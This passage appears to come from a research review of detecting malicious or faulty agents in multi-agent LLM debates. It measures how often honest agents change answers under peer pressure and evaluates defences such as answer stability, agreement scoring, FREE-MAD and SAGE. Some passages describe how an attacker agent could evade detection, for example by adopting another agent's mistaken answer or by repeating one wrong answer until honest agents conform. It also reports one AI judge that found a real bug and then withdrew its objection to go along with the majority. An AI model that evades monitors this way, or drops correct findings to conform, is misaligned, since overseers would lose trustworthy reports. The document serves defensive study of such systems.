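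With no peers involved, the agents changed their answers in 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs, or 37%. Seeing peers' answers raised this share to 47%, and seeing their reasoning raised it to 51%. No agent in these groups was malicious, so every change would be a false alarm for a detector that flags changed answers. A detector that flags unchanged answers would do about as badly, since it would flag the other 49% when agents saw their peers' reasoning.

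These rates come only from questions on which honest agents already disagreed. If no agent changed its answer on the other questions, the rate for reconsidering alone would be about 8% over the whole set. An attacker can also create a dispute on an easy question, but honest agents seem to change their answers much less often in that case. In a separate test, three constructed peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right answer. Over the 14,055 cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had initially answered correctly, GPT-4o gave up its answer in 5% and Qwen3-Plus in 3%. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

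How often honest agents change their answers also depends on the model. On the MMLU-Pro questions their own groups disagreed on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents changed 12% of their answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus agents changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus agents changed fewer, 48%, when they could see their peers' answers. A stability threshold that suits one of these models would be useless for the other. The rate also varied by subject within a single model. For GPT-4o, it ranged from 24% on history questions to 47% on mathematics.

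The wording of the request also affects how often agents change their answers. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports a similar effect in six open models of up to 9 billion parameters. These models lost 10.3% of their correct answers after a plain request to double-check, and 19.7% after six lines of neutral reminders such as "Please review the question carefully".

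### Changes after reading peers

Comparing an agent's behaviour with and without peers shows how many of its answer changes are due to the peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing peers' answers, but in 1,342 of those cases the agent had also changed its answer when reconsidering alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* counts a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone and then adopted a peer's answer. That happened in 960 cases, or 29% of the 3,277 stable pairs. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer after seeing only the peers' answers and switched only after reading their reasoning.

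| What preceded the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Harmful flips are a minority in every row. A defender that reversed every flip would undo more corrections than errors in the first two rows, and slightly fewer in the third. In about a third or more of the flips, the agent exchanged one wrong answer for another, which left accuracy unchanged. Agents that saw one another's reasoning were right 45.9% of the time, up from 36.9% at first. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had read one another's reasoning or had only reconsidered alone.

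How likely an agent is to change its answer depends strongly on how many peers share it. Among agents that were right at first and kept their answer when alone, 68% abandoned it after seeing the other answers if no peer shared it, and 96% did so after reading the reasoning. If three of the four peers shared it, only 6% abandoned it in either case. The two signals therefore tend to fail together, because an honest agent that is the only one with the right answer has low neighbour agreement from the start and is also the most likely to flip in the next round. Requiring both signals before flagging an agent protects such an agent less than one might expect.

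Much of what looks like social pressure may be a response to repeated text. When Hu and Qu showed models six unattributed lines asserting the same wrong answer, the models gave up 66.5% of their correct answers. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. When the six lines named an option that did not exist, the models gave up only 15.2%. Hu and Qu also report that repeating one wrong answer can persuade a model more than adding distinct speakers who each give it once. In a debate, a single attacker that repeats itself could therefore make honest agents change their answers as readily as a real majority would.

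Evidence on whether peers do more harm than good is mixed. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that, compared with groups of peers with mixed opinions, unanimous wrong peers increased harmful revisions much more than unanimous correct peers increased beneficial ones. But the asymmetry seems to depend on the baseline. Hu and Qu drew on the same pool of questions but used asking the question again, with nothing added, as their baseline. Compared with that, unattributed wrong assertions increased harmful revisions by 56 points, and unattributed correct ones increased beneficial revisions by 55 or 56.

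### What remains after an agent gives in

An agent that states a new answer may still compute the old one internally. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of the old answer inside the model. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The agent has to get from the building to Spain and then to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. After the agent answers correctly, three scripted peers all give the answer to a different question, such as Rome, and the agent answers again.

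A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates one layer's numbers into a ranking of the words the model is close to producing. Ni and Zou measured how often "Spain" ranked among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000, just as the agent began its second answer. They subtracted the same rate for an unrelated country. A score of 0 means Spain appears no more often than the unrelated country, and a score of 1 means Spain always appears and the unrelated country never does.

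Among agents that adopted their peers' answer, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. So at least some of the agents that said "Rome" were still computing the step that leads to "Madrid". Strengthening the internal signal for the missing step restored the original answer in 41% of trials for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, while strengthening the signal for an unrelated entity did so in 8% and 9%. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

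These scores do not measure belief, and a low score is especially uninformative. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a set answer regardless of their own view, the score dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to 0 in the other models, although the agents had learned nothing new. The method requires access to the model's internals and covers only facts that the model reliably knows, which made up between 3% and 9% of the main dataset. A vote based on internal readings was also less accurate than an ordinary vote for all four models in the first revision round of unscripted debates between three copies of a model.

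Ni and Zou's most useful result for the stability signal does not require access to the model's internals. They repeated the test with the agent's first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)", and again with it left out, so that the agent gave its first answer only after its peers had answered.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Own answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
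| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

With one edit to the transcript, the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B kept its answer fell from at most 92% to at most 11%, although the model, questions and peers were unchanged. Self-stability therefore depends partly on the prompt, and scores from two debate systems are comparable only if both show agents the same history. The procedure Wynn and colleagues describe shows each agent its own previous response, which should make most agents steadier.

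*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found a bias that fits the first three rows. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, and resisted changing it. They also gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice. These tendencies have opposite effects, and which is stronger may differ by model. Llama, the exception in the table, also received its peers' statements in a different chat format, so the cause of its different result is unclear.

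### Telling harmful revisions from helpful ones

Since honest agents change their answers so often, a defender might try to block only the harmful changes. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that this is as hard as knowing which initial answers were right. When a question has only one right answer, changing a right answer always makes it wrong and changing a wrong answer can't be harmful, so a change is harmful exactly when the initial answer was right.

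Hu states this as a proposition about any signal S that is available without an answer key. Let F be the set of cases in which an agent changed its answer, and let g be any way of turning S into a score. Then

$$\sup_g \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{harmful}}\big(g(S)\mid F\big)=\sup_g \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{first answer right}}\big(g(S)\mid F\big)$$

The left side is the best achievable separation of harmful revisions from other revisions, and the right side is the best achievable separation of revisions that began with a right answer from those that began with a wrong one. They are equal because the harmful revisions are exactly the ones that began with a right answer.

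In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answers that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers pick the reverse, and the model switches to their answer. To block that revision, a filter would have to determine that heat flows from warm to cold, in which case it could have answered the question itself.

Hu is too generous in calling revisions away from wrong answers "beneficial". In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, half of the initially wrong agents that changed their answers on their own switched to another wrong answer. A defender who knows that the first answer was wrong can conclude that the revision did no harm, but not that it helped. Finding the helpful revisions is harder than the proposition implies, because the defender must also judge the new answer.

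The proposition leaves open how well a model's own signals predict whether its answer is right, so Hu tested several, including stated confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, and its internal activations. Across six model families, the best signal predicted whether the initial answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89, averaging about 0.72 over the main comparisons. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, as Hu assumes in a simulation, a filter with an AUROC of 0.72 and equal error rates catches about 66% of harmful revisions and blocks 34% of the others. At 0.89, the figures are 81% and 19%. In the same simulation, a filter needed an AUROC of about 0.96 to stop groups that start out mostly wrong from settling on the wrong answer.

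Using larger models or combining signals helped little. The AUROC levelled off between 0.73 and 0.83 as the Qwen2.5 models grew, and it was only 0.67 for the 72-billion-parameter version on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A classifier based on the model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than guessing. Hu also pushed activations along the internal direction that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Moderate pushes changed the rates of harmful and beneficial revisions by nearly equal amounts. The strongest push was more selective in Qwen2.5-3B, where it cut harmful revisions by 63 points and beneficial ones by 30. Hu rejects it as a filter because of the lost corrections, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable effect.

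Hu calls the measured range a ceiling, but it is the best result from the signals and scoring rules Hu tried, and others could exceed it. Those signals also cover only what a model reveals about itself, so although the proposition applies equally to neighbour agreement, Hu's measurements do not cover it. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* comes closer to testing neighbour agreement. Its predictor used nine features from round 0, including the agent's confidence and the number of peers sharing its answer. It predicted which agents would adopt a peer's answer with an AUROC of 0.804, but predicted harmful adoptions with an AUROC of only 0.661.

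The same paper then tested an intervention based on the first of these predictions. The researchers told the fifth of agents most likely to conform not to change their answers merely because others disagreed. Harmful adoptions in that group fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. When they used the answer key to select agents that had been right at first, a similar instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the highest-risk fifth. The deployable version lacked this knowledge of who was right, as Hu's argument predicts.

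Hu's proposed remedies add information before an agent revises. One is to avoid presenting unanimous peers, because a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. Another is to have agents state in advance what would justify changing their answer. In a small test with one model, about 37% of 76 harmful revisions were judged to break the agent's own rule, although the judge was from the same model family. Hu most emphasizes an outside source of truth, such as a tool, a document search or a stronger verifier. This remedy follows from the proposition, but Hu's experiments do not test it.

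### Whether this limit covers malicious agents

Hu's argument is about revisions by honest agents. Applying it to attackers also requires assuming that a malicious agent's changes of answer are the harmful ones. This is often true of an agent that answers honestly at first and then turns malicious, as in Fan and colleagues' tests. But an honest agent misled by its peers also changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so knowing that the first answer was right can't distinguish the two.

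In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, honest agents that saw their peers' answers switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one in 501 of the 5,200 pairs, or 9.6%. A defender with a perfect answer key could flag every agent that makes this switch. In a group of four honest agents and one attacker that always makes it, the defender would flag an average of 0.39 honest agents for each attacker, so 28% of the flagged agents would be honest. Without the key, a defender who flagged every change of answer would flag 1.9 honest agents per attacker. The key prevents most false accusations but still leaves many, at least on disputed questions.

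Detecting an attacker can also be easier than judging a revision, because the defender may notice signs unrelated to correctness. Honest GPT-4o agents that had read their peers' reasoning rarely moved to an answer that none of those peers had given (38 of the 5,200 pairs, or 0.7%). A rule that flags such moves would cause very few false alarms with this model, but an attacker could easily evade it by waiting until another agent makes a mistake and then adopting that answer. The rule would also fail with some other models. In Ni and Zou's unscripted debates, 414 of 648 Qwen3.6-27B agents that were right in the first revision round later switched to an answer no peer had given in that round, for reasons the experiment could not establish.

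So the range of 0.64 to 0.89 is not an upper limit on detecting attackers, because a defender who follows the same agents over many questions can learn which ones are unreliable without judging any single revision well. The proposition also does not cover an attacker that never changes its answer. Theory predicts that such an attacker will be the most stable agent in the group.

An attacker succeeds by getting honest agents to make harmful revisions, and a defender that hasn't identified the attacker has to find those revisions among the helpful ones. Faulty agents pose a similar problem. The only thing wrong with a faulty agent is its answers, so detecting one on a single question requires knowing the correct answer.

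### Consistency across repeated runs

Even if stability can't identify attackers, it may help a little in judging which honest agents to trust, based on a rough check of the data from *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Of the agents that kept their initial answer when reconsidering alone, 45% were right. Of those that changed, 24% had been right before and 38% were right afterwards. Stability predicts whether the initial answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.61, which is better than guessing. But a vote would count the revised answers, so discounting the agents that changed would favour answers that were right 45% of the time over answers that were right 38% of the time.

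A cleaner test is to run the same agent several times with no peers and no memory of its earlier answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents, built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or Llama 3.1 70B, could search, retrieve a document or give a final answer. On questions where an agent took at most two different sequences of actions over its ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41–65% where it took four or more.

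Part of that gap exists because agents are both more consistent and more accurate on easy questions. After controlling for difficulty, Mehta still found a clear relationship between the two for Gemini, weak ones for GPT-5 and Llama, and none for Claude, which was so often consistent and correct that there was little variation to explain. The best consistency measure detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, consistency beat the agents' own confidence ratings for all three models tested, with AUROCs of 0.65–0.74 against 0.48–0.55. Hu's AUROCs for repeated sampling on multiple-choice questions were lower, between 0.53 and 0.71, and drawing up to 24 samples barely improved them.

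The main weakness of answer stability as a sign of unreliability is that some agents are consistently wrong. This happened on 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions and accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. On the hardest questions, automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong, although about 30% of those were correct answers worded slightly differently. Answer stability can't distinguish an agent that confidently repeats a mistake from an attacker that repeats a lie.

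Repeated runs nevertheless avoid two of the problems with self-stability in a debate, because the agent sees neither its earlier answer nor its peers' answers. When an answer was accepted only if three separate runs agreed, accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the four models. However, those models then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini, the fourth model, gained about one percentage point. The method takes three times as many runs, and the defender must be able to restart the agent at will, which is unlikely when the agent belongs to someone else.

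## How debate removes disagreement between honest agents

In the Friedkin-Johnsen example with easily swayed agents, neighbour agreement could no longer be used to distinguish between agents once they all gave the same answer. With real language models and no attacker, a single round of debate can bring a group close to full agreement while barely improving its accuracy.

### How fast disagreement disappears

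Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct. In round 0, each judge decided alone. In three further rounds, each saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning per judge, and decided again. The correct verdicts came from running the code against a full set of tests. The table covers the 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

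| Round | Unanimous verdicts | 4–3 splits | Wrong majorities | Decisions changed by a test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | 10 | 24 | 8 of 2,037 |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 22 | 0 |

In round 0, the majority was wrong in 24 cases. At least one judge dissented in 16 of them, so a defender who checked every split vote would have found two thirds of the errors. Debate corrected only two of the 24 decisions, and by round 3 the remaining 22 errors were all unanimous. Every judge in those 22 cases had a neighbour agreement of 1, as did nearly every judge that got a case right.

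In the first round of debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority shown to the judge. One judge found a real bug, then withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers had called the code correct.

These figures come from fairly easy cases. Shu started with 600 pieces of code but dropped any for which a judge's response contained no readable verdict, and most of the dropped pieces were disputed. Over all 600, only 25% of the round 0 verdicts were unanimous. Most of the unreadable responses involved one model. With that model excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. On 141 mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%.

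Other agents' arguments explain little of the drop in disagreement. The judges' verdicts were unanimous on 43.2% of 280 pieces of code at first, and on 83.6% after each judge reconsidered alone. Unanimity reached 89.6% when the judges saw each other's verdicts and 93.9% when they saw the reasoning too. Honest agents often change their answers when they reconsider, and here those changes mostly led to the same verdict. The task may be unusual in this respect, since there were only two possible verdicts and the models ran at temperature 0.

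### Replacing one judge's vote with a test result

Evidence from outside the group might correct it when the judges can't. Shu ran each piece of code on a fixed 20% of its tests and turned the result into a vote of "correct" if the code passed and "incorrect" if it failed. Shu then replaced each of the seven judges in turn with this vote, for a total of 291 × 7 = 2,037 replacements per round.

Replacing one vote can change a seven-judge decision only if the split is 4–3. Suppose four judges accept faulty code and three reject it. If the code fails a test and that result replaces one of the votes to accept, the code is rejected 4–3. If five judges had accepted it, the code would still be accepted 4–3 after the same replacement.

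In round 0, the test result contradicted the majority in two of the ten 4–3 splits. In each of those two, replacing any one of the four majority votes with the test result changed the decision, which accounts for the eight changes in the table, all of them corrections. Two 4–3 splits remained after round 1, but the test result must have agreed with the majority in both, or it would have changed those decisions. From round 2 on there were no 4–3 splits, so replacing one vote could not have changed a decision, even with a perfect test.

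The benefit in round 0 was also small, averaging 0.39 percentage points over the seven replacements, with a confidence interval that reaches zero. A test can also overrule the whole panel instead of replacing one vote. When Shu allowed this only for narrow splits, it raised accuracy by 0.69 points before debate and never applied afterwards. When the test could overrule any decision after debate, accuracy fell by 0.34 points, because two-thirds of the decisions it overturned had been right.

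### When to measure agreement

In Shu's data, at least one judge dissented on 176 of the 291 pieces of code in round 0, on 14 in round 1 and on 2 in round 3. A defender should therefore record agreement in round 0, before agents read one another's answers or even reconsider their own.

Averaging agreement over all rounds weakens the signal. Suppose one of seven judges dissents in round 0 and agrees with the others from round 1 onward. In round 0, the dissenter agrees with none of its six peers and scores 0, while each of the others agrees with five of six and scores 0.83. Averaged over rounds 0 to 3, the scores are 0.75 and 0.96, so the gap shrinks from 0.83 to 0.21.

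Later rounds can still expose an agent that keeps disagreeing with the others, since honest judges rarely disagree for that long. However, an honest agent that is right and unusually slow to change its answer would look the same, and an attacker that joins the majority in round 1 would show no disagreement after round 0.

Debate does not always produce agreement, either. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had groups of ten copies of the same small model debate for three rounds. In the control condition, the agents revised their answers without seeing their peers' responses. On GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics word problems with unusually large numbers, an average of 42.3% of the Ministral-3-8B agents shared the most common answer after debate, compared with 55.2% after revising alone. As in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, low agreement was not a sign of an attack.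 With Qwen2.5-7B, however, debate raised the share from 73.0% to 83.5%.

Restricting which peers each agent could read did little to preserve disagreement. When Qwen agents read two peers instead of nine, the rate at which they adopted the most common peer answer fell only from 73.4% to 69.4% on GSM-Hard.

### How many independent voters remain

Agents that are all usually right will often agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that they depend on one another. What matters for a vote is whether they make their mistakes on the same questions. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, express this as an effective number of voters. They mark each agent right or wrong on every question and estimate the correlation ρ between the agents' marks. For three agents,

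$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

The formula gives the number of independent marks, $n_{\text{eff}}$, whose average has the same variance as the average of three marks with correlation ρ.

Suppose each agent is right on 60% of questions. If their errors are independent, two agents are both right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions. If they are always right or wrong together, both are right on 60%. The correlation, ρ, measures where the real figure falls between these two. If both are right on 48%, halfway between, ρ is 0.5 and the three agents count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent voters.

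For each of three models, Batra and colleagues had three copies either debate or reflect alone for twelve rounds. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, the debating groups ended with 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters (a correlation of 0.90–0.97), and the reflecting groups with 1.70 to 2.10 (0.21–0.38). When a defender compares an agent with its two neighbours after such a debate, the two neighbours therefore provide hardly more evidence than one would.

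The difference is smaller when the questions on which the copies agreed from the start are included. With those questions included, the debating groups had 1.07 effective voters after three rounds, and the reflecting groups had 1.27 to 1.62. Even without communication, three copies of one model are therefore equivalent to far fewer than three independent voters.

Reflection also preserved much more disagreement in Batra and colleagues' experiment than the second look did in Shu's. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, only about 36% of the reflecting groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with 94–99% of the debating groups. Batra and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which leaves more room for chance differences.

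Debate mostly spread the initial majority's answer. Groups that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous within three rounds settled on that answer 73–83% of the time, depending on the model. For two of the three models, this share was about the same whether the group ended up right or wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 points over the initial vote, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection.

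### When the minority is right

The initial majority's advantage does the most harm when only a minority has the right answer. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from one stronger and two weaker models, and compared the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups. It also lowered accuracy in seven groups on MMLU and in four on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on MMLU in a group made up of the two weaker models. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

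Across these groups, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. As in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce these changes.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured changes of answer separately in each direction. In the table, "right to wrong" is the share of agents with a right answer that switched to a wrong one in the next round, and "wrong to right" is the share of agents with a wrong answer that switched to the right one. MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult MMLU subjects.

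| Questions and model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Group accuracy after debate | Group accuracy after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
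| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than revising alone in every row, although the two Llama differences could be chance. Wrong agents can switch to right answers at a higher rate than right agents switch to wrong ones without any overall gain, because the two groups differ in size. If 60 of every 100 Qwen agents are right on MMLU-Hard, a round loses about 7.7 right answers and adds about 7.6. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that the vote must have cancelled out individual gains wherever the first rate was higher, but in this example there are no gains to cancel out.

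At least one of the ten agents was right but the group's answer was wrong on between 5.7% and 32.3% of the questions. The highest figure is for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where an agent is unlikely to guess the right number. On MMLU-Hard, with four options and ten agents, some of the right answers were probably guesses, so the 13.7–24.3% there overstates how much knowledge the groups lost.

A majority vote cannot recover a correct answer that only a minority holds, however good the minority's reasoning is. A language model judging the debate could, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that such judges also tend to side with the larger group. Their alternative, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings into a tree. Where the tree branches, a model compares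 the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better supported one. The model's input still includes the number of agents that took each branch, but its training uses cases where the majority was wrong and rewards it for choosing the minority's branch.

On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), AgentAuditor found the right answer in 81.8% of cases where only a minority of agents had it, compared with 72.7% for an ordinary judge. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor agreed with it in 91.7% of cases, and the judge did in 83.3%. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor scored 65.4% when the minority was right and 97.3% when the majority was. The paper's results table lists only 6.7% for the judge in the GSM8K minority cases. This may be a misprint, because the text reports a lead of roughly 9 points over the judge on both question sets, which implies a score of about 56%.

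The ordinary judge and AgentAuditor both sometimes overturn a correct majority, so whether they beat a majority vote depends on how often the minority is right. Among AMC cases where either the majority or the minority has the right answer, the ordinary judge beats the vote only if the minority is right in more than about 19% of cases, and AgentAuditor only if it is right in more than about 9%.

### When the majority is usually right

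He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured how often the minority is right after debate. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions from six sets and debated for two rounds. They ended with a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by up to 19.2 points. (This figure counts the majority as right in every other split, but on questions with more than two options both sides may have been wrong.)

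The share varied widely between question sets:

| Question set | Splits | Minority right |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 47.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 33 | 42.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 27.6% |
| GSM8K | 76 | 21.1% |
| MMLU-STEM | 236 | 20.8% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 14.0% |

The case for penalising dissent is strongest on WinoGrande. Its questions have only two options, so one side of every split is right, and the majority was right in 86% of splits. Picking one of the three agents at random would give the right answer in only 62% of all the splits. On CommonsenseQA, the majority was right in at most 53% of splits. In almost half of the splits, a rule that flagged the dissenter would have flagged the only agent with the right answer. CommonsenseQA is also the dataset on which debate lowered accuracy in all of Wynn and colleagues' groups.

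Even on WinoGrande, agreement after debate was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Subtracting the split cases from the totals shows that unanimous answers were right about 84% of the time, no more often than the majority answer when the agents split two to one. A defender could trust two agreeing agents over a third that disagreed, but had no reason to trust an answer more when all three agreed.

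It is difficult to decide case by case when to believe the minority. Given the full debate transcripts, GPT-4o overturned 70 wrong majorities but made 94 other changes that He and colleagues count as errors, so by their measure accuracy fell by 1.37 points. They trained a small classifier on features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its answer and how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. It made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. That gain is probably optimistic, because they chose a separate threshold for each question set using the same predictions they report. With one threshold for all sets, the gain was 1.08 points.

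The classifier did best on GSM8K, where it overturned 11 majorities and was right every time. A minority that is right about a calculation can often point to the majority's arithmetic error. On CommonsenseQA, where the minority was right most often, the classifier overturned only 5 of 115 majorities and was wrong about 2 of those 5.

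## Defences that score answers and trajectories

The classifier from He and colleagues chose between the sides of a split based on how each side had behaved during the debate. Several defences apply a fixed formula to the same kind of evidence, and their designers present them as protection against faulty or malicious agents. Most studies of these defences measure only the group's accuracy, which can stay high even when a defence has not identified any attackers.

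### Awarding points in every round

*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last-round vote with a score that each answer builds up over the whole debate. In round 0, each agent gives its answer 20 points. In later rounds, an agent that repeats its previous answer gives it another 20. An agent that changes its answer takes 25 points from the old answer and gives 30 to the new one. The rule divides all the points in round k by k + 1, so round 1 counts half as much as round 0, and round 2 a third as much. The answer with the most points wins, and ties are settled at random.

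Cui and colleagues treat a change of answer as a sign that the agent has found a better one. To make this true, they use a prompt to warn agents that some peers may be malicious, forbid them from adopting an answer because the majority holds it, and tell them to keep their own answer unless they can definitely determine whether the others are correct. They give later rounds less weight because agents have read more of each other's messages by then and are more likely to be conforming.

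The five-agent example, in which A is correct, shows how the scoring works. The table uses the harder version, where the attacker misleads both agent 2 and agent 3.

| Agent | Answers in rounds 0, 1, 2 | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | A, A, A | 36.7 | 0 |
| 2, honest, misled | A, B, B | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| 3, honest, misled | A, B, B | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| 4, honest, corrected | B, A, A | 21.7 | 7.5 |
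| 5, attacker | B, B, B | 0 | 36.7 |
| Total | | 73.3 | 87.5 |

Agent 2, for instance, gives A 20 points in round 0. In round 1 it takes back 25/2 = 12.5 of them and gives B 30/2 = 15, and in round 2 it gives B another 20/3 = 6.7. B wins, as it would in a vote on the last round. If each agent gave its current answer 20 points per round, with the same discount for later rounds, A would win by 93.3 to 90. The extra points for changing answers therefore make the group choose the wrong answer, because the rule rewards agents 2 and 3 as if they had discovered something when they had been misled.

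The rule can also keep a group from adopting an attacker's answer. Suppose all four honest agents start with A, the attacker answers B, and there is one round of revision. If the attacker misleads two of them, B wins a vote on the last round by three to two, but A wins on score by 75 to 60. If it misleads three, B wins under both rules. The score can withstand one more misled agent than the vote because it also counts the initial answers.

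Whether a changed answer deserves extra points depends on how often it is right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents that changed their answers when reconsidering alone were right less often than those that kept theirs, which would be a reason to give new answers fewer points than repeated ones. However, those agents did not have the anti-conformity prompt, which could make changes more reliable. Changes may also be more reliable in Cui and colleagues' groups, which combine Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with much stronger models. A weak agent that switches to a strong agent's answer is probably correcting a mistake.

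Comparing four versions of the system, all run without any attack, shows how much the scoring contributes. The figures are average accuracy after one round of revision.

| Prompt | Majority vote on the last round | Points over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Anti-conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

The scoring adds 7 to 9 points and the prompt adds 2 to 3. This ablation is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how the scoring treats answer changes. It doesn't test a version that counts all the rounds without rewarding changes, or one that votes on the initial answers alone. Debate often replaces a correct initial majority with a wrong one, so much of the gain could come simply from including round 0 in the count.

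Cui and colleagues also tested the system under what they call a communication attack, in which half the agents could send messages but not receive them. The groups had four agents, built from Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and answered 80 questions from each of four sets on mathematics, logical fallacies and cryptography. The accuracy of the majority-vote versions fell by up to 20%, while the versions with trajectory scoring stayed close to their normal accuracy and sometimes slightly exceeded it.

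An agent that receives no messages has little reason to change its answer, so it mostly gains points for repeating it. Cutting agents off also protects them from their peers' mistakes, which is how Cui and colleagues explain the occasional improvement. The result is evidence that the scoring tolerates lost messages, but it doesn't show whether the scoring can handle an attacker that argues for a wrong answer, because none of the agents in this test lied.

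The method also doesn't try to identify bad agents, because it scores answers rather than agents. In the example, the attacker gives B the same number of points as agent 1 gives A.

### Combining agreement with a second attempt

A defence can score the agents instead of their answers. Quamar, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning*, do this in a system called SAGE, using two measures. The first is the share of all responses, including the agent's own, that give the same answer. The second, prefix consistency, is a form of answer stability. The system gives the agent the first 60% of its own response and asks it to write the rest. If the new ending reaches the same answer, the agent scores 1, and otherwise 0. The total is

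$$\text{score} = \text{agreement} + 0.5 \times \text{prefix consistency}$$

Prefix consistency has an advantage over self-stability in a debate, because no peer's message comes between the two answers. An honest agent that would later give in to the majority can still get the highest score. The measure resembles the repeated runs in Mehta's experiments, except that the agent starts from its own earlier reasoning. If that reasoning contains a mistake, the agent will probably repeat it.

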